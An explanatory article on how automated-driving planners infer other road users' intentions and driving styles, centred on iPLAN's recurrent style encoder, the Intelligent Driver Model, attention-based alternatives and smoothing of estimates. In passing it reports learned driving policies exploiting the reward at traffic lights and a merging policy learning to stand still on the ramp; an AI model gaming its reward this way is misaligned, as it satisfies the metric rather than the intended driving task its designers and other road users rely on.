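# How automated vehicles infer the intentions of other road users, and where the inference fails

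## What can an automated car not see about the drivers around it?

In automated driving, intention inference means estimating what other road users are about to do, and how they tend to drive, from how they have been moving. An automated car uses cameras, laser scanners and similar sensors to work out where nearby vehicles are and how fast they are travelling. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes such machines as working in a loop of seeing, thinking and acting, in which each action changes what the sensors pick up next. The part that chooses the car's next move is called the planner, and the car it controls is called the ego vehicle. The planner has to forecast the surrounding traffic because a gap that is open now may close in two seconds. That forecast depends on the other drivers, but the sensors cannot pick up much of what matters about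 them.

In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) simulated an automated car merging from a ramp onto a main road where five vehicles were travelling at 10 metres per second. Two of their runs differed only in the time headway of one driver, who started 121.6 metres from the merge point. Time headway is how many seconds behind the car ahead a driver likes to stay, and this driver's was around 1 second in one run and around 2 in the other. Every vehicle had the same starting position and speed in both runs, so the automated car's sensors would have recorded the same scene at the start. When the automated car sped up to claim the gap in front of this driver, the 2-second driver let it in. The 1-second driver took half a second to react and then accelerated to shut it out, and the automated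 car merged ahead of a more patient driver farther back.

*Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, treats merging from a ramp as a problem of estimating each driver's willingness to yield before the lane runs out. Vehicles could avoid this problem by exchanging their plans by radio. Liu and colleagues note that most decision-making methods assume such an exchange, but they rightly reject the assumption as impractical, because human drivers don't transmit whether they will let the next car go first.

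### Intention, driving style and momentary response

*A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) distinguishes a vehicle's physical state, meaning its position, orientation and speed, from the driver's internal state, which includes goals, habits and the driver's own picture of the traffic. Sensors measure the physical state, with some error. The internal state is a hidden, or latent, variable, which means that nobody can measure it directly and it has to be estimated from its effects.

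Part of a driver's internal state is intention, which is what the driver is about to do, such as turn left, change lane, overtake or let a merging car in. Most of the models that Brown and colleagues reviewed represent intention as a short list of options and give each a probability. The options may be routes at a junction, while at a merge they may be the gaps a car could enter, or whether the driver behind a gap will yield. An intention can change from one second to the next.

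An automated car cannot directly observe the driving style of the people around it. *A review of research on driving styles and road safety* (Sagberg, Selpi and colleagues, 2015) defines driving style as a habitual way of driving that distinguishes a driver or a group of drivers, and it counts automatic habits as well as deliberate choices. Style would include how much space someone leaves, how fast they like to go and how hard they brake. (Brown and colleagues use the wider word "trait", which also covers skill, fatigue and distraction.) Even equipment inside a car cannot measure style directly. *DriveDNA* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026), which collected driving logs from 465 people, treats style as the driver-specific pattern that remains in the car's motion after allowing for the vehicle and the conditions. Its recording devices were in the participants' own cars, but they captured the accelerator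 pedal in only 40% of drives. An automated car in the next lane can observe only the other car's motion.

Drivers also respond to traffic from moment to moment. When a truck stops, everybody behind it brakes. *iPLAN* (Wu, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) describes a planning system that estimates this response separately from driving style. It calls the immediate reaction to nearby positions and speeds the "instant incentive" and style the "behavioral incentive". The separation matters for estimating style, because a system that treated every hard brake as a sign of temperament would classify the driver behind the truck as aggressive. Sagberg and colleagues accordingly exclude from their definition of style any behaviour that the driving conditions alone determine.

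An automated car can infer another driver's habits, intentions and attention only from how that driver's car moves. For example, when the automated car is merging from a ramp, the car behind the gap might speed up slightly. Its driver may always close gaps, or may have decided just this once not to let anybody in. The driver may also be keeping pace with a car ahead that has pulled away, without having noticed the ramp.

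Researchers also disagree about how constant a driver's style is. Liu and colleagues assume a style that does not vary with the surroundings, and Wu and colleagues hold each driver's strategy fixed for one simulated drive. Sagberg and colleagues allow that a person may have several styles for different conditions. Assuming a constant style probably does little harm in a merge that takes ten seconds, but it is harder to defend when a planner keeps using its estimate of a driver from a motorway into a town centre.

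### Overconfident planners and timid ones

A planner can ignore drivers' internal states. In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) built two baseline planners that do, and tested them on crossing a simulated four-lane motorway from the rightmost lane to the leftmost within a kilometre. One baseline treats every driver as the same "normal" driver and plans as though it knew exactly how each car will respond. It will therefore move into a gap expecting the other driver to make room, even if that driver is aggressive and won't. Sunberg and Kochenderfer call this planner overconfident.

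One conservative baseline planner models the full range of drivers, from timid to aggressive, but draws each driver's character afresh at every time step, so the same driver could be patient now and furious three quarters of a second later. Watching a driver therefore doesn't improve the plan, and the car stays just as cautious. Observation can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. The baseline treats a driver's character as aleatory, although it is epistemic, since a few seconds of watching can narrow it down.

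Planners also go wrong because other drivers react to the automated car. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) describes many systems as predicting how everyone else will move and only then choosing a plan, so the predictions don't depend on what the car does. In dense traffic, these systems predict no gap between the other cars, so no plan looks safe and the car stays where it is, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem. The natural fix is to make a separate prediction for each possible plan. Mustafa and colleagues warn that this can overcorrect, because the calculation assumes that the automated car always acts first and the others always adapt, so the planner ends up relying on them to get out of the way.

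Human drivers also can't be sure what other drivers intend, so they inch forward at a merge to see whether the next car slows.

### A driving style in five numbers

To estimate a style, a program needs some way of writing it down. Liu and colleagues, like Sunberg and Kochenderfer, use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, applied to traffic jams on German motorways. It gives a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $g$ to the car ahead, and the speed $\Delta v$ at which it is closing on that car:

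$$\text{acceleration} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{g^*}{g}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad g^* = g_0 + Tv + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The 1 in the brackets, taken alone, gives the driver's full acceleration $a$. The formula subtracts a speed term that grows as the car nears $v_0$, the speed its driver would choose on an empty road. This term reaches 1 at $v_0$, so the acceleration falls to zero there. The exponent $\delta$ sets how late the acceleration fades. With $\delta = 1$ the driver eases off from the start, while with a very large $\delta$ the driver accelerates fully right up to $v_0$. Treiber and colleagues expect realistic behaviour to lie between these extremes, and use 4.

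The remaining term models braking. It is $a$ times the square of the ratio of $g^*$, the driver's desired gap, to the actual gap, so it subtracts a quarter of $a$ at twice the desired gap and four times $a$ at half the desired gap. The desired gap has three parts: a distance $g_0$ that the driver keeps even at a standstill, a distance $Tv$ that grows with speed ($T$ is the time headway from the merge), and an allowance for closing in on the car ahead, which also depends on $b$, the driver's comfortable braking rate.

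Sunberg and Kochenderfer give these values for three kinds of driver. They started from published figures and adjusted some slightly so that the normal driver falls exactly halfway between the other two.

| Parameter | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed $v_0$ (m/s) | 27.8 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| Time headway $T$ (s) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Standstill gap $g_0$ (m) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
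| Maximum acceleration $a$ (m/s²) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Comfortable braking $b$ (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Suppose a timid driver and an aggressive one are each travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 40 metres behind a car moving at the same speed. Since $\Delta v$ is zero, the desired gap includes no allowance for closing in. The timid driver wants a gap of 4 + 2 × 25 = 54 metres but has only 40, so the braking term is (54/40)² = 1.82. The speed term is (25/27.8)⁴ = 0.65. The brackets come to 1 − 0.65 − 1.82 = −1.47, and multiplying by 0.8 gives an acceleration of about −1.2 m/s², so the timid driver brakes.

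The aggressive driver wants a gap of only 25 metres and has 40. The braking term is 0.39 and the speed term is 0.17. Subtracting both from 1 leaves 0.44, and multiplying by 2.0 gives an acceleration of about 0.9 m/s². The normal driver, who has almost exactly the desired gap, slows at about 0.4 m/s². If the timid and aggressive drivers held their accelerations for one second, the timid car would be doing 23.8 m/s and the aggressive one 25.9 m/s. Sensors can detect a difference of that size, which is why an automated car can infer a driver's hidden style at all.

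The difference between the timid and aggressive drivers' desired gaps grows when they are gaining on the car ahead. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the timid driver's desired gap increases from 54 metres to 124, and the aggressive driver's from 25 to about 50.

The IDM covers only speed along a lane, so Sunberg and Kochenderfer add a companion model, MOBIL, for lane changes. MOBIL has three more numbers per driver, including a politeness factor between 0 and 1, which is the weight a driver puts on the acceleration that neighbours would gain or lose. That makes eight numbers in total, though fewer might be enough. In one version of their simulation the eight vary independently, in another a single "aggressiveness" value determines them all, and a third lies in between. If real drivers who are bold in one respect are bold in every respect, an automated car can infer a good deal about the gap a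 driver will accept from that driver's speed alone.

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) needs another rule to represent yielding, because it reacts only to the car ahead in the same lane. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) gives each main-road driver a cooperation level $c$ between 0 and 1. The driver treats the merging car as the car ahead if it would reach the merge point in less than $c$ times the driver's own time. Suppose the main-road car is 4 seconds away and the merging car is 3 seconds away. A driver with $c = 1$ makes room, because 3 is less than 4. With $c = 0.5$ the threshold is 2 seconds, so the driver ignores the merging car. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that people may not drive quite like this, and the same caution applies to the IDM, whose drivers never run into the car ahead.

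### Learning from recorded motion

Formulas of this kind depend on someone having picked the right numbers. The alternative is to train a neural network on the observation history (another vehicle's recorded positions and speeds over the last few time steps), so that training determines what the network keeps.

A recurrent network suits such a record because it processes a sequence one step at a time, combining its memory of earlier steps with the newest reading. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) introduced the kind now called the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. It has two gates, whose values lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current input and the old memory. The update gate sets how much of the old memory is kept. At 0.9, the updated memory is nine tenths old memory and one tenth new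 content. The reset gate sets how much of the old memory goes into that new content. When it is near 0, the new content reflects the current reading alone. Training can thus produce some units that hold on to a slow pattern, such as steady cruising, and others that respond to a sudden brake.

Cho and colleagues joined two such networks into an encoder-decoder. The encoder reads an English phrase word by word, and its memory after the last word is a fixed-length summary of the phrase. The decoder turns this summary into a French phrase, also word by word. The two networks are trained together, so the summary has to contain what the decoder needs.

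A network that translates English into French by first summarizing the English sentence can also be used to predict driving. Its input becomes a vehicle's last few positions and speeds, and its output becomes the next few. The summary must then contain whatever in the past helps predict the future. If driving style helps, some trace of it should end up in the summary, even though no one defined style for the network. Whether the resulting numbers should be called driving style is a separate question.

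An estimate is useful only if the car acts on it, and engineers can use reinforcement learning to train the part that chooses the action. That part follows a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the aim as choosing the policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards. The program drives a simulated car through many episodes, each a complete run such as one attempt at a merge, and shifts the policy towards actions that earned more reward.

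In Bouton and colleagues' version, the car loses 1 point for a collision and earns 1 for reaching a spot 50 metres past the merge. Its only incentive to hurry is that each time step of delay multiplies the bonus by 0.95, so the bonus is worth about 0.36 after 20 steps and 0.13 after 40. This incentive was not enough when they trained the policy in dense traffic from the start, and the car learned to stand still on the ramp, which never loses a point. They avoided this by starting with lighter traffic and gradually adding cars.

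The policy in iPLAN chooses one of five actions at each step: change lanes to the left, change lanes to the right, speed up, slow down, or do nothing. Its inputs are the positions and speeds of the vehicles in view and the current estimates of their drivers.

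## How does a recurrent encoder-decoder turn past motion into an estimate of driving style?

In iPLAN, the planner's estimate of another driver is a separate list of numbers that a programmer could inspect. For each nearby vehicle, one network produces eight numbers, a style code meant to represent how that driver tends to drive. A second network estimates the instant incentive. Wu and colleagues publish the layer sizes, the training losses and several of the alternatives they tried, so a reader can follow one neighbouring vehicle through the whole system.

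### Fifty scripted drivers

Wu and colleagues trained and tested iPLAN in Heterogeneous Highway, a two-dimensional simulator that they adapted from an open-source program called highway-env. Its road has eight lanes and carries 55 vehicles. Five of them are learning cars, each with its own separately trained copy of iPLAN, and fixed rules control the other 50. An episode lasts 90 time steps. In the "mild" version of the traffic, 80% of the scripted drivers are normal, 10% are aggressive and 10% are conservative, which works out at 40, 5 and 5 vehicles. The "chaotic" version has a 40/30/30 mix, or 20, 15 and 15. The three types differ in these settings:

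| Setting | Normal | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual speed (m/s) | 23–25 | 35–40 | 23–25 |
| Top speed (m/s) | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Desired acceleration (m/s²) | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Desired braking (m/s²) | 5.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| Desired distance to the car ahead (m) | 5.0 + one car length | 0.5 | 8.0 + one car length |
| Desired time gap (s) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The aggressive drivers' acceleration and braking settings are three times those of the aggressive drivers in Sunberg and Kochenderfer's simulation, and their usual speed is at least 10 m/s above everyone else's. On an open lane, a few speed readings would be enough to identify one. Normal and conservative drivers are harder to tell apart because they cruise at the same speed. They differ only in how much room they leave and how hard they accelerate and brake, so they look alike when neither has a car ahead.

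A learning car receives the ID number, position and velocity of up to 15 other vehicles within 100 metres ahead or behind and 20 metres to either side. PyPI's *Heterogeneous Highway-env for iPLAN* page, which distributes the simulator's code, lists the broadcasting of vehicle IDs among the changes to the original program. With these IDs, the car doesn't have to work out which readings belong to the same vehicle, as it would on a real road.

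The car earns up to 0.4 points per step for its speed, scaled from 20 to 30 m/s, and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right. A collision subtracts 1 point and ends that car's run, so a car that crashes halfway through the episode can also miss out on over 20 points.

### A game with hidden parameters

Wu and colleagues formulate the problem as a partially observable stochastic game with hidden parameters. It is a game because each driver pursues their own reward, stochastic because chance affects the outcome of their combined actions, and partially observable because each driver perceives only some of the traffic. Driver $i$ has hidden parameters $z_i = \{\beta_i, \zeta_i\}$, where $\beta_i$ is the behavioral incentive (the driving style) and $\zeta_i$ is the instant incentive. Other drivers can record where vehicle $i$ goes but cannot observe its actions, its rewards or $z_i$.

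Each learning car therefore keeps its own estimates for every neighbour $j$, which it updates at each time step $t$:

$$\hat\beta_j^t \sim f_\beta\left(\cdot \mid h_j^t,\ \hat\beta_j^{t-1}\right), \qquad \hat\zeta_j^t \sim f_\zeta\left(\cdot \mid o_j^t,\ \hat\beta_j^t,\ \hat\zeta_j^{t-1}\right)$$

The hats mark estimates, $h_j^t$ is the observation history of vehicle $j$, and $o_j^t$ is the latest observation of that vehicle. The style estimate depends on the history and the previous style estimate. The instant estimate depends on the latest observation, the current style estimate and its own previous value.

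The formulation assumes that each driver's strategy stays the same throughout an episode, although it may change between episodes. A learning car starts each episode knowing nothing about the particular drivers it will meet, but what it observes at step 5 is still evidence about a driver's strategy at step 60. The scripted drivers satisfy this assumption because the simulator fixes their settings, but a real driver can violate it, for example after a distressing phone call halfway along the motorway.

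The assumption fits $\beta$ better than $\zeta$. A driver's response to a braking truck lasts only as long as the truck is braking, so the response changes from step to step and only the driver's tendency to respond in a certain way can stay fixed.

### From ten past states to eight numbers

If a neighbouring car has been in view for thirty time steps, iPLAN uses only its last ten observed states as the observation history. Wu and colleagues say this history covers "the previous few seconds" but don't give the length of a time step, so ten steps can't be converted exactly into seconds.

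The encoder is a single-layer GRU with 32 units, so its memory holds 32 numbers. It has only four or five thousand trainable weights, which is tiny by the standards of current neural networks. It processes the ten states in order, together with the previous style code for the same car, and outputs a new code of eight numbers. iPLAN blends the new code with the old one so that the estimate changes gradually. Every code starts the episode at zero, which stands for a neutral driver.

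The decoder, a GRU with 64 units, takes the same ten states plus the style code and predicts the car's next ten states. During training, the simulator's recording of what the car did next provides the correct answer, and the loss measures how far off the prediction was:

$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{N\,t_h}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left\lVert \mathcal{D}\left(h_j^t,\ \hat\beta_j^t\right) - h_j^{t+t_h}\right\rVert_1$$

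Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the decoder, $N$ is the number of vehicles, $t_h$ is the number of steps (ten), and $h_j^{t+t_h}$ is the sequence of states that vehicle $j$ actually went through. The double bars with the subscript 1 denote the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute errors. If the decoder places one car 2 metres too far back at each of the ten steps and gets everything else right, the errors add up to 20, and dividing by ten steps gives a loss of 2. If it also gets that car's speed wrong by 0.5 m/s at every step, the loss rises to 2.5. Because the formula adds metres to metres per second, the relative weight of position and speed errors depends on the scale of the inputs.

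Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to reduce this loss, so the code holds whatever helps to forecast the next ten states. The loss has no term for driving style. The simulator's settings determine which cars are aggressive, but the encoder never receives a car's type and training never compares the code with it. None of the code's eight numbers is assigned a meaning such as "aggressiveness". The driving reward doesn't shape the code directly, because iPLAN uses it to update only the policy and the critic (a network that estimates future reward). A trait that matters for safety but has little effect on the next ten states, such as how a driver would react to being cut up, may barely affect the code until something provokes it.

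In the translation system that Cho and colleagues built, the summary had to contain what the decoder needed, because the decoder never received the English sentence. That argument is weaker for iPLAN, whose decoder receives the raw history as well as the code and could in principle forecast from the history alone. The code can add information from before the ten-step window, carried forward through the previous estimate. Suppose a car cut into a tiny gap twenty steps ago and has been sitting calmly behind a lorry since then. Its last ten states look like those of any patient driver, and only the code could still hold the evidence that it isn't one. An estimate of lasting style should retain that evidence, but training encourages this only to the extent that the evidence improves the forecast.

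*Connected and Automated Vehicles in Mixed-Traffic* (Venkatesh, Le and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter design for an automated car on a main road that meets a human driver coming from a ramp. Its encoder, two fully connected layers followed by a recurrent network, compresses everything observed so far into one short state. The decoder receives only that state and the automated car's next action, so the state has to contain everything the decoder uses about the human driver. The action input lets the forecast depend on what the automated car does, which iPLAN's style decoder doesn't allow. The decoder outputs a probability distribution over the human driver's future states, whereas iPLAN outputs a single forecast.

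Venkatesh and colleagues tested the forecasts on recorded traffic from the public Next-Generation Simulation dataset. Their planner relies on an observer, such as a drone, to send the human driver's position, speed and acceleration to the automated car instantly and without error. This is a generous assumption. iPLAN assumes less, because its cars never receive other drivers' actions. Arbabi et al. (2022), in *Planning for Autonomous Driving via Interaction-Aware Probabilistic Action Policies*, trained a recurrent encoder-decoder directly on recordings of human drivers interacting with each other, so that the planner could anticipate, for example, that a driver would yield to a lane change.

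### The response to the traffic of the moment

iPLAN's second module estimates the instant incentive, so it has to relate each car to the vehicles around it, such as a truck braking ahead. Its first part is a graph attention network. It treats the vehicles as points in a graph and computes a score for each pair from their current positions and velocities and their style codes. It then scales the scores so that the weights around each vehicle add up to 1, and describes each vehicle by a weighted sum of information about the others. For the car behind the truck, the truck might get a weight of 0.8, while the other vehicles share the remaining 0.2.

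A GRU with 32 units combines the result with its memory of earlier steps. The updated memory is the instant-incentive estimate, as Wu and colleagues specify in a shorter workshop version of their paper. The estimate isn't strictly instantaneous, because the GRU can carry information from one step to the next. It can also differ between an aggressive and a conservative driver behind the same truck, because the style codes are among the inputs.

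A separate GRU, also with 32 units, turns the instant estimate into a forecast. It starts with the estimate as its memory and the current observation as its input, and predicts the state one step ahead. It then uses each prediction as the next input until it has predicted five steps, so an error in one step carries over into the next. The loss is again the average absolute error, over all the vehicles and the five steps. Unlike the style decoder, this decoder receives no history beyond the current observation, so anything it uses from the past must be in the instant estimate.

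The policy takes its inputs as one long list and passes them through layers of 64 units to pick an action. A conventional controller then turns an action such as "faster" into a path along the road. Wu and colleagues train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that keeps each change to the policy small.

The car uses neither decoder to choose its actions. The policy receives the estimates but not the predicted paths, so the car never checks a plan against a forecast of where its neighbours will be. Forecasting trains the encoders, so it can improve the driving only through its effect on the estimates. Wu and colleagues report that iPLAN's cars avoided collisions more often than cars with the same kind of policy but no estimates.

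### How well the design choices hold up

iPLAN's design descends from LILI, an earlier robot-learning method that used fully connected layers in its encoder. Such an encoder takes all ten states as a flat list and doesn't represent their order explicitly. Wu and colleagues compared the recurrent version of iPLAN with one that used three fully connected layers of 64 units and the same eight-number code. The recurrent version earned more reward in both mild and chaotic traffic. They report the comparison only as curves of reward over training, without summary figures, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size.

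They also tried an L2 loss, which squares the errors, adds them up and takes the square root. If ten predicted positions are each 1 metre off, the L1 norm is 10 and the L2 norm is about 3.2. If nine are exact and the last is 10 metres off, the L1 norm is still 10 but the L2 norm rises to 10. So for the same total error, an L2 loss penalises a forecast more heavily when the error is concentrated in a few steps.

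After 950,000 training steps in chaotic traffic, the L1 version had a mean reward of 53.3 over 32 test episodes, and the L2 version had 48.2. The standard deviations were 9.5 and 11.9. That makes the gap about 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The standard error also captures only the variation between test episodes. Each version had a single training run, from the same random seed, and reinforcement learning can turn out quite differently from one seed to the next. Even the choice of checkpoint matters. With the same seed, the L1 version scored 56.5 after 1,200,000 steps, a change of more than half the gap between the two losses. The evidence for L1 is therefore weak. (The scores must also be on a different scale from the rewards that Wu and colleagues describe, which can add up to at most 45 in an episode.)

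A test of weight sharing is even less conclusive. In iPLAN, each of the five learning cars trains its own encoders and decoders. When the cars shared one set, the mean reward fell from 56.5 to 52.9. Wu and colleagues conclude that sharing degrades performance, but their p-value is 0.195, so a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five if sharing made no difference. The question matters somewhat in practice because a manufacturer would presumably install the same software in every car.

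Wu and colleagues also ran tests in Non-Cooperative Navigation, a simpler simulated world in which three agents each try to reach a landmark without colliding. There the history is five steps long and the second module predicts only two steps. Increasing the style module's hidden layer from 64 to 128 units helped in the first half of training in the easier scenario, but the reward then fell below that of the smaller network, which they attribute to overfitting. Adding graph attention to the style module lowered the reward and slowed the system.

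### Attention in place of recurrence

A GRU has a built-in weakness for this job. It updates its memory at every step, so evidence from an early step has to survive all the later updates. Attention, the operation at the core of the transformer, avoids this by giving the network direct access to every step at once. The network compares a query, which represents what it is looking for, with a key for each step, and uses the match to decide how much of that step's content, or value, to take:

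$$\text{attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If a car braked hard eight steps ago and has driven steadily since, that step can still get a weight of 0.6. *A Hybrid Input based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Change Decision-Making* (2025) applies attention to a task close to iPLAN's. A transformer uses the surrounding vehicles' past positions to predict where they will be, and a reinforcement-learning policy decides whether to change lane.

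The closest modern counterpart to iPLAN's style encoder is part of LCDrive, a much larger NVIDIA system that takes in camera images and outputs the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds (Tan, Chitta and colleagues, 2025, *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). LCDrive encodes each of the 64 nearest vehicles from ten states recorded over one second; iPLAN also uses ten states. The encoder adds a time-step marker to each state because attention alone ignores order. A single learned query then weighs the ten steps and produces one vector per vehicle. The encoder came from a network already trained to predict vehicles' paths, so it learned from forecasting, as iPLAN's did.

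iPLAN then keeps a separate code for each driver, whereas LCDrive uses a second round of attention to compress the 64 vectors into two tokens (vectors that a transformer handles as single units of input) that represent the surrounding traffic as a whole. A small language model adapted for driving proposes one second of its own driving, predicts the two tokens for the resulting traffic, and repeats these steps until it has covered five seconds of driving. It does this twice, with different proposals, before it outputs a path.

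LCDrive has little opportunity to learn a particular driver's style. Its inputs cover 1.6 seconds of history, so its two tokens can't reflect a habit that didn't show in that time, but iPLAN's code can retain evidence from the moment a vehicle came into view. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that LCDrive has no easy way to turn its tokens into something a person could read, for instance to show passengers the car's predictions.

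Some recent systems combine attention with explicit estimates. *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* (2025) replaces the decoder with a layer that classifies the driver's intention, so the output is still a named category. In *MPCFormer* (2025), a transformer encoder-decoder processes past trajectories and local map features, and a conventional optimising planner works out the car's path. The network takes 50 to 60 milliseconds and the planner 25 to 95, which together fit within the 200 milliseconds between plans. The model of human driving in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) applies attention to the history of a vehicle and its seven neighbours, but still uses a hidden code, which it adds as an explicit latent variable. During training, an encoder infers this variable partly from the action the driver took. That action is unknown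 when the model runs, so the model samples the variable from a learned distribution.

### Estimates inside larger models

Many of the newest planners have no component that outputs an estimate of another driver. If such a network distinguishes patient drivers from impatient ones, the distinction is spread across the numbers passed between its layers.

*Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) examines PlanT 2.0, a driving model with 41.4 million parameters that learned by imitating an expert driving program on 500,000 scenes. The model receives a list of the surrounding objects, each represented as tokens. Each of its eight layers has eight attention heads, so every decision involves 64 separate tables of attention weights. The paper challenges the idea that these tables show which vehicles mattered to the decision. The same caution applies to iPLAN's graph attention, whose weights Wu and colleagues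 describe as the relative importance of interactions.

*PlanTRansformer* (2026) combines prediction and planning in a single transformer, which takes in the vehicles' past trajectories, the map and the lanes the car could reach. *Driving on Registers* (2026) doesn't use a list of vehicles. It compresses the camera images into a small set of tokens and generates and scores possible paths directly from them. *PlanWAM* (2026) trains by forecasting, as iPLAN does, but it forecasts a compressed version of the whole future scene. During training, one branch receives the real future and another learns to match it from the past alone. Only the second branch runs in the car.

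*Auto-JEPA* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "intent" to mean the future motion of the ego vehicle itself. The model takes four frames from the front camera, four past positions of the car and a route command, and is trained without labels for the motion of other vehicles. To test whether other road users influenced the predicted intent, Yang and colleagues masked parts of the image. Masking areas that contained moving road users changed the prediction 2.97 times as much, on average, as masking random areas of the same size, and had the larger effect in 71.1% of scenes. In one example, hiding the car directly ahead changed the plan, while hiding a car in the next lane that wasn't interacting with the ego vehicle made almost no difference. These results show that the model responds to the presence of other vehicles. They don't establish whether it responds to how their drivers behave,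 because hiding a vehicle removes both the obstacle and any evidence of its driver's style.

Other systems keep iPLAN's hidden parameters but do not explicitly estimate them. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one policy by having it drive every vehicle in a simulator called Gigaflow for a total of 1.6 billion kilometres. Each simulated driver gets its own random weights for goals such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the flow of traffic. The policy receives the weights of the driver it is controlling, but not other drivers' weights or destinations. Its six-million-parameter network is feed-forward, with no recurrent memory in which to build up a picture of a particular driver. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues argue that it must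 therefore learn to be robust to unpredictable drivers. This is an alternative to estimating style, because a car that drives safely next to any type of driver has less need to know which type it has met.

Among later self-play systems, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) replaces the simple feed-forward network with a transformer, although its policies scored below Gigaflow's on two benchmarks. The paper traces the gap to specific failures, such as policies exploiting the reward at traffic lights. *TerraTransfer* (2026) redraws each driver's weights at the start of an episode and then holds them fixed, which is the same assumption about time that iPLAN makes. In *CounterPlay* (2026), the policy acts on its whole observation history as well as its own style setting. This gives it the information it would need to infer that the car behind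 is impatient, but its training objective has no separate term for that inference, and nobody can read the result as a list of eight numbers.

It may still be possible to recover some of what these networks represent. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) trained simple linear classifiers, known as probes, on the internal numbers of transformers that forecast motion. The probes detected interpretable features with high accuracy. When Taş and Wagner shifted the internal numbers in the direction associated with a feature, the forecasts changed accordingly and remained physically feasible. A probe for driving style would need examples of drivers whose style is already known, and recordings of ordinary traffic don't include that information.

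## How is the estimate kept steady from one moment to the next?

iPLAN's encoder produces a new style code for each nearby car at every time step, and its training loss doesn't penalise sudden changes in the code. A driver who brakes for a pothole might therefore look cautious for a few steps and then ordinary again, without having changed at all. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues move the old estimate only part of the way towards the encoder's latest output:

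$$\hat\beta_j^t = \eta\,\mathcal{E}\left(h_j^t,\ \hat\beta_j^{t-1}\right) + (1-\eta)\,\hat\beta_j^{t-1}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder, and $\eta$ (eta) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves toward the new output. At $\eta = 1$ the new output would replace the old estimate entirely, and at $\eta = 0$ the estimate would stay at its starting value of zero. Wu and colleagues call this rule a soft update.

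They justify it partly by arguing that a driver's style changes slowly, so an estimate of it should approach the true value without abrupt jumps. Their support for this is weak, since they cite a 1998 study by Swettenham and colleagues of how infants shift attention between social and non-social stimuli. The assumption does hold in their simulator, where the scripted drivers' styles never change.

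Wu and colleagues also argue that limiting the change between consecutive estimates makes the policy more stable. The policy receives the style codes as inputs, so if a neighbour's code flips between two values, the policy may flip between "faster" and "slower".

### How much smoothing costs

If the encoder ignored the old estimate, the soft update would be ordinary exponential smoothing. With $\eta = 0.1$, for example, the newest encoder output would have a weight of 0.1 in the estimate, the one before it 0.09, the one before that 0.081, and so on.

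Suppose one number in a driver's code has settled at 0, and the driver then changes so that the encoder's output jumps to 1 and stays there. The estimate moves to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and after $n$ steps it reaches $1 - 0.9^n$. It passes 0.5 at step 7 and 0.9 at step 22.

Now suppose that the driver doesn't change, but the encoder's output has a random error at each step, independent of the errors before it. The variance of a weighted sum of independent errors is the variance of one error multiplied by the sum of the squared weights:

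$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left[\eta(1-\eta)^k\right]^2 = \frac{\eta}{2-\eta}$$

For $\eta = 0.1$ this is 0.053. Its square root is 0.23, so the typical error shrinks to about 23% of its original size. Other values of $\eta$ trade speed against noise differently:

| $\eta$ | Steps to cover half of a sudden change | Steps to cover 90% | Random error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 35 | 114 | 10% |
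| 0.1 | 7 | 22 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 7 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 58% |

With $\eta = 0.02$, the estimate would take longer than a 90-step episode to cover 90% of the change. Wu and colleagues don't state the value they used in the paper or its appendices. Their code's documentation, PyPI's *Codebase for iPLAN*, describes a switch that turns soft updating on or off, but doesn't give $\eta$ either. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper how quickly iPLAN revises its estimate of a driver.

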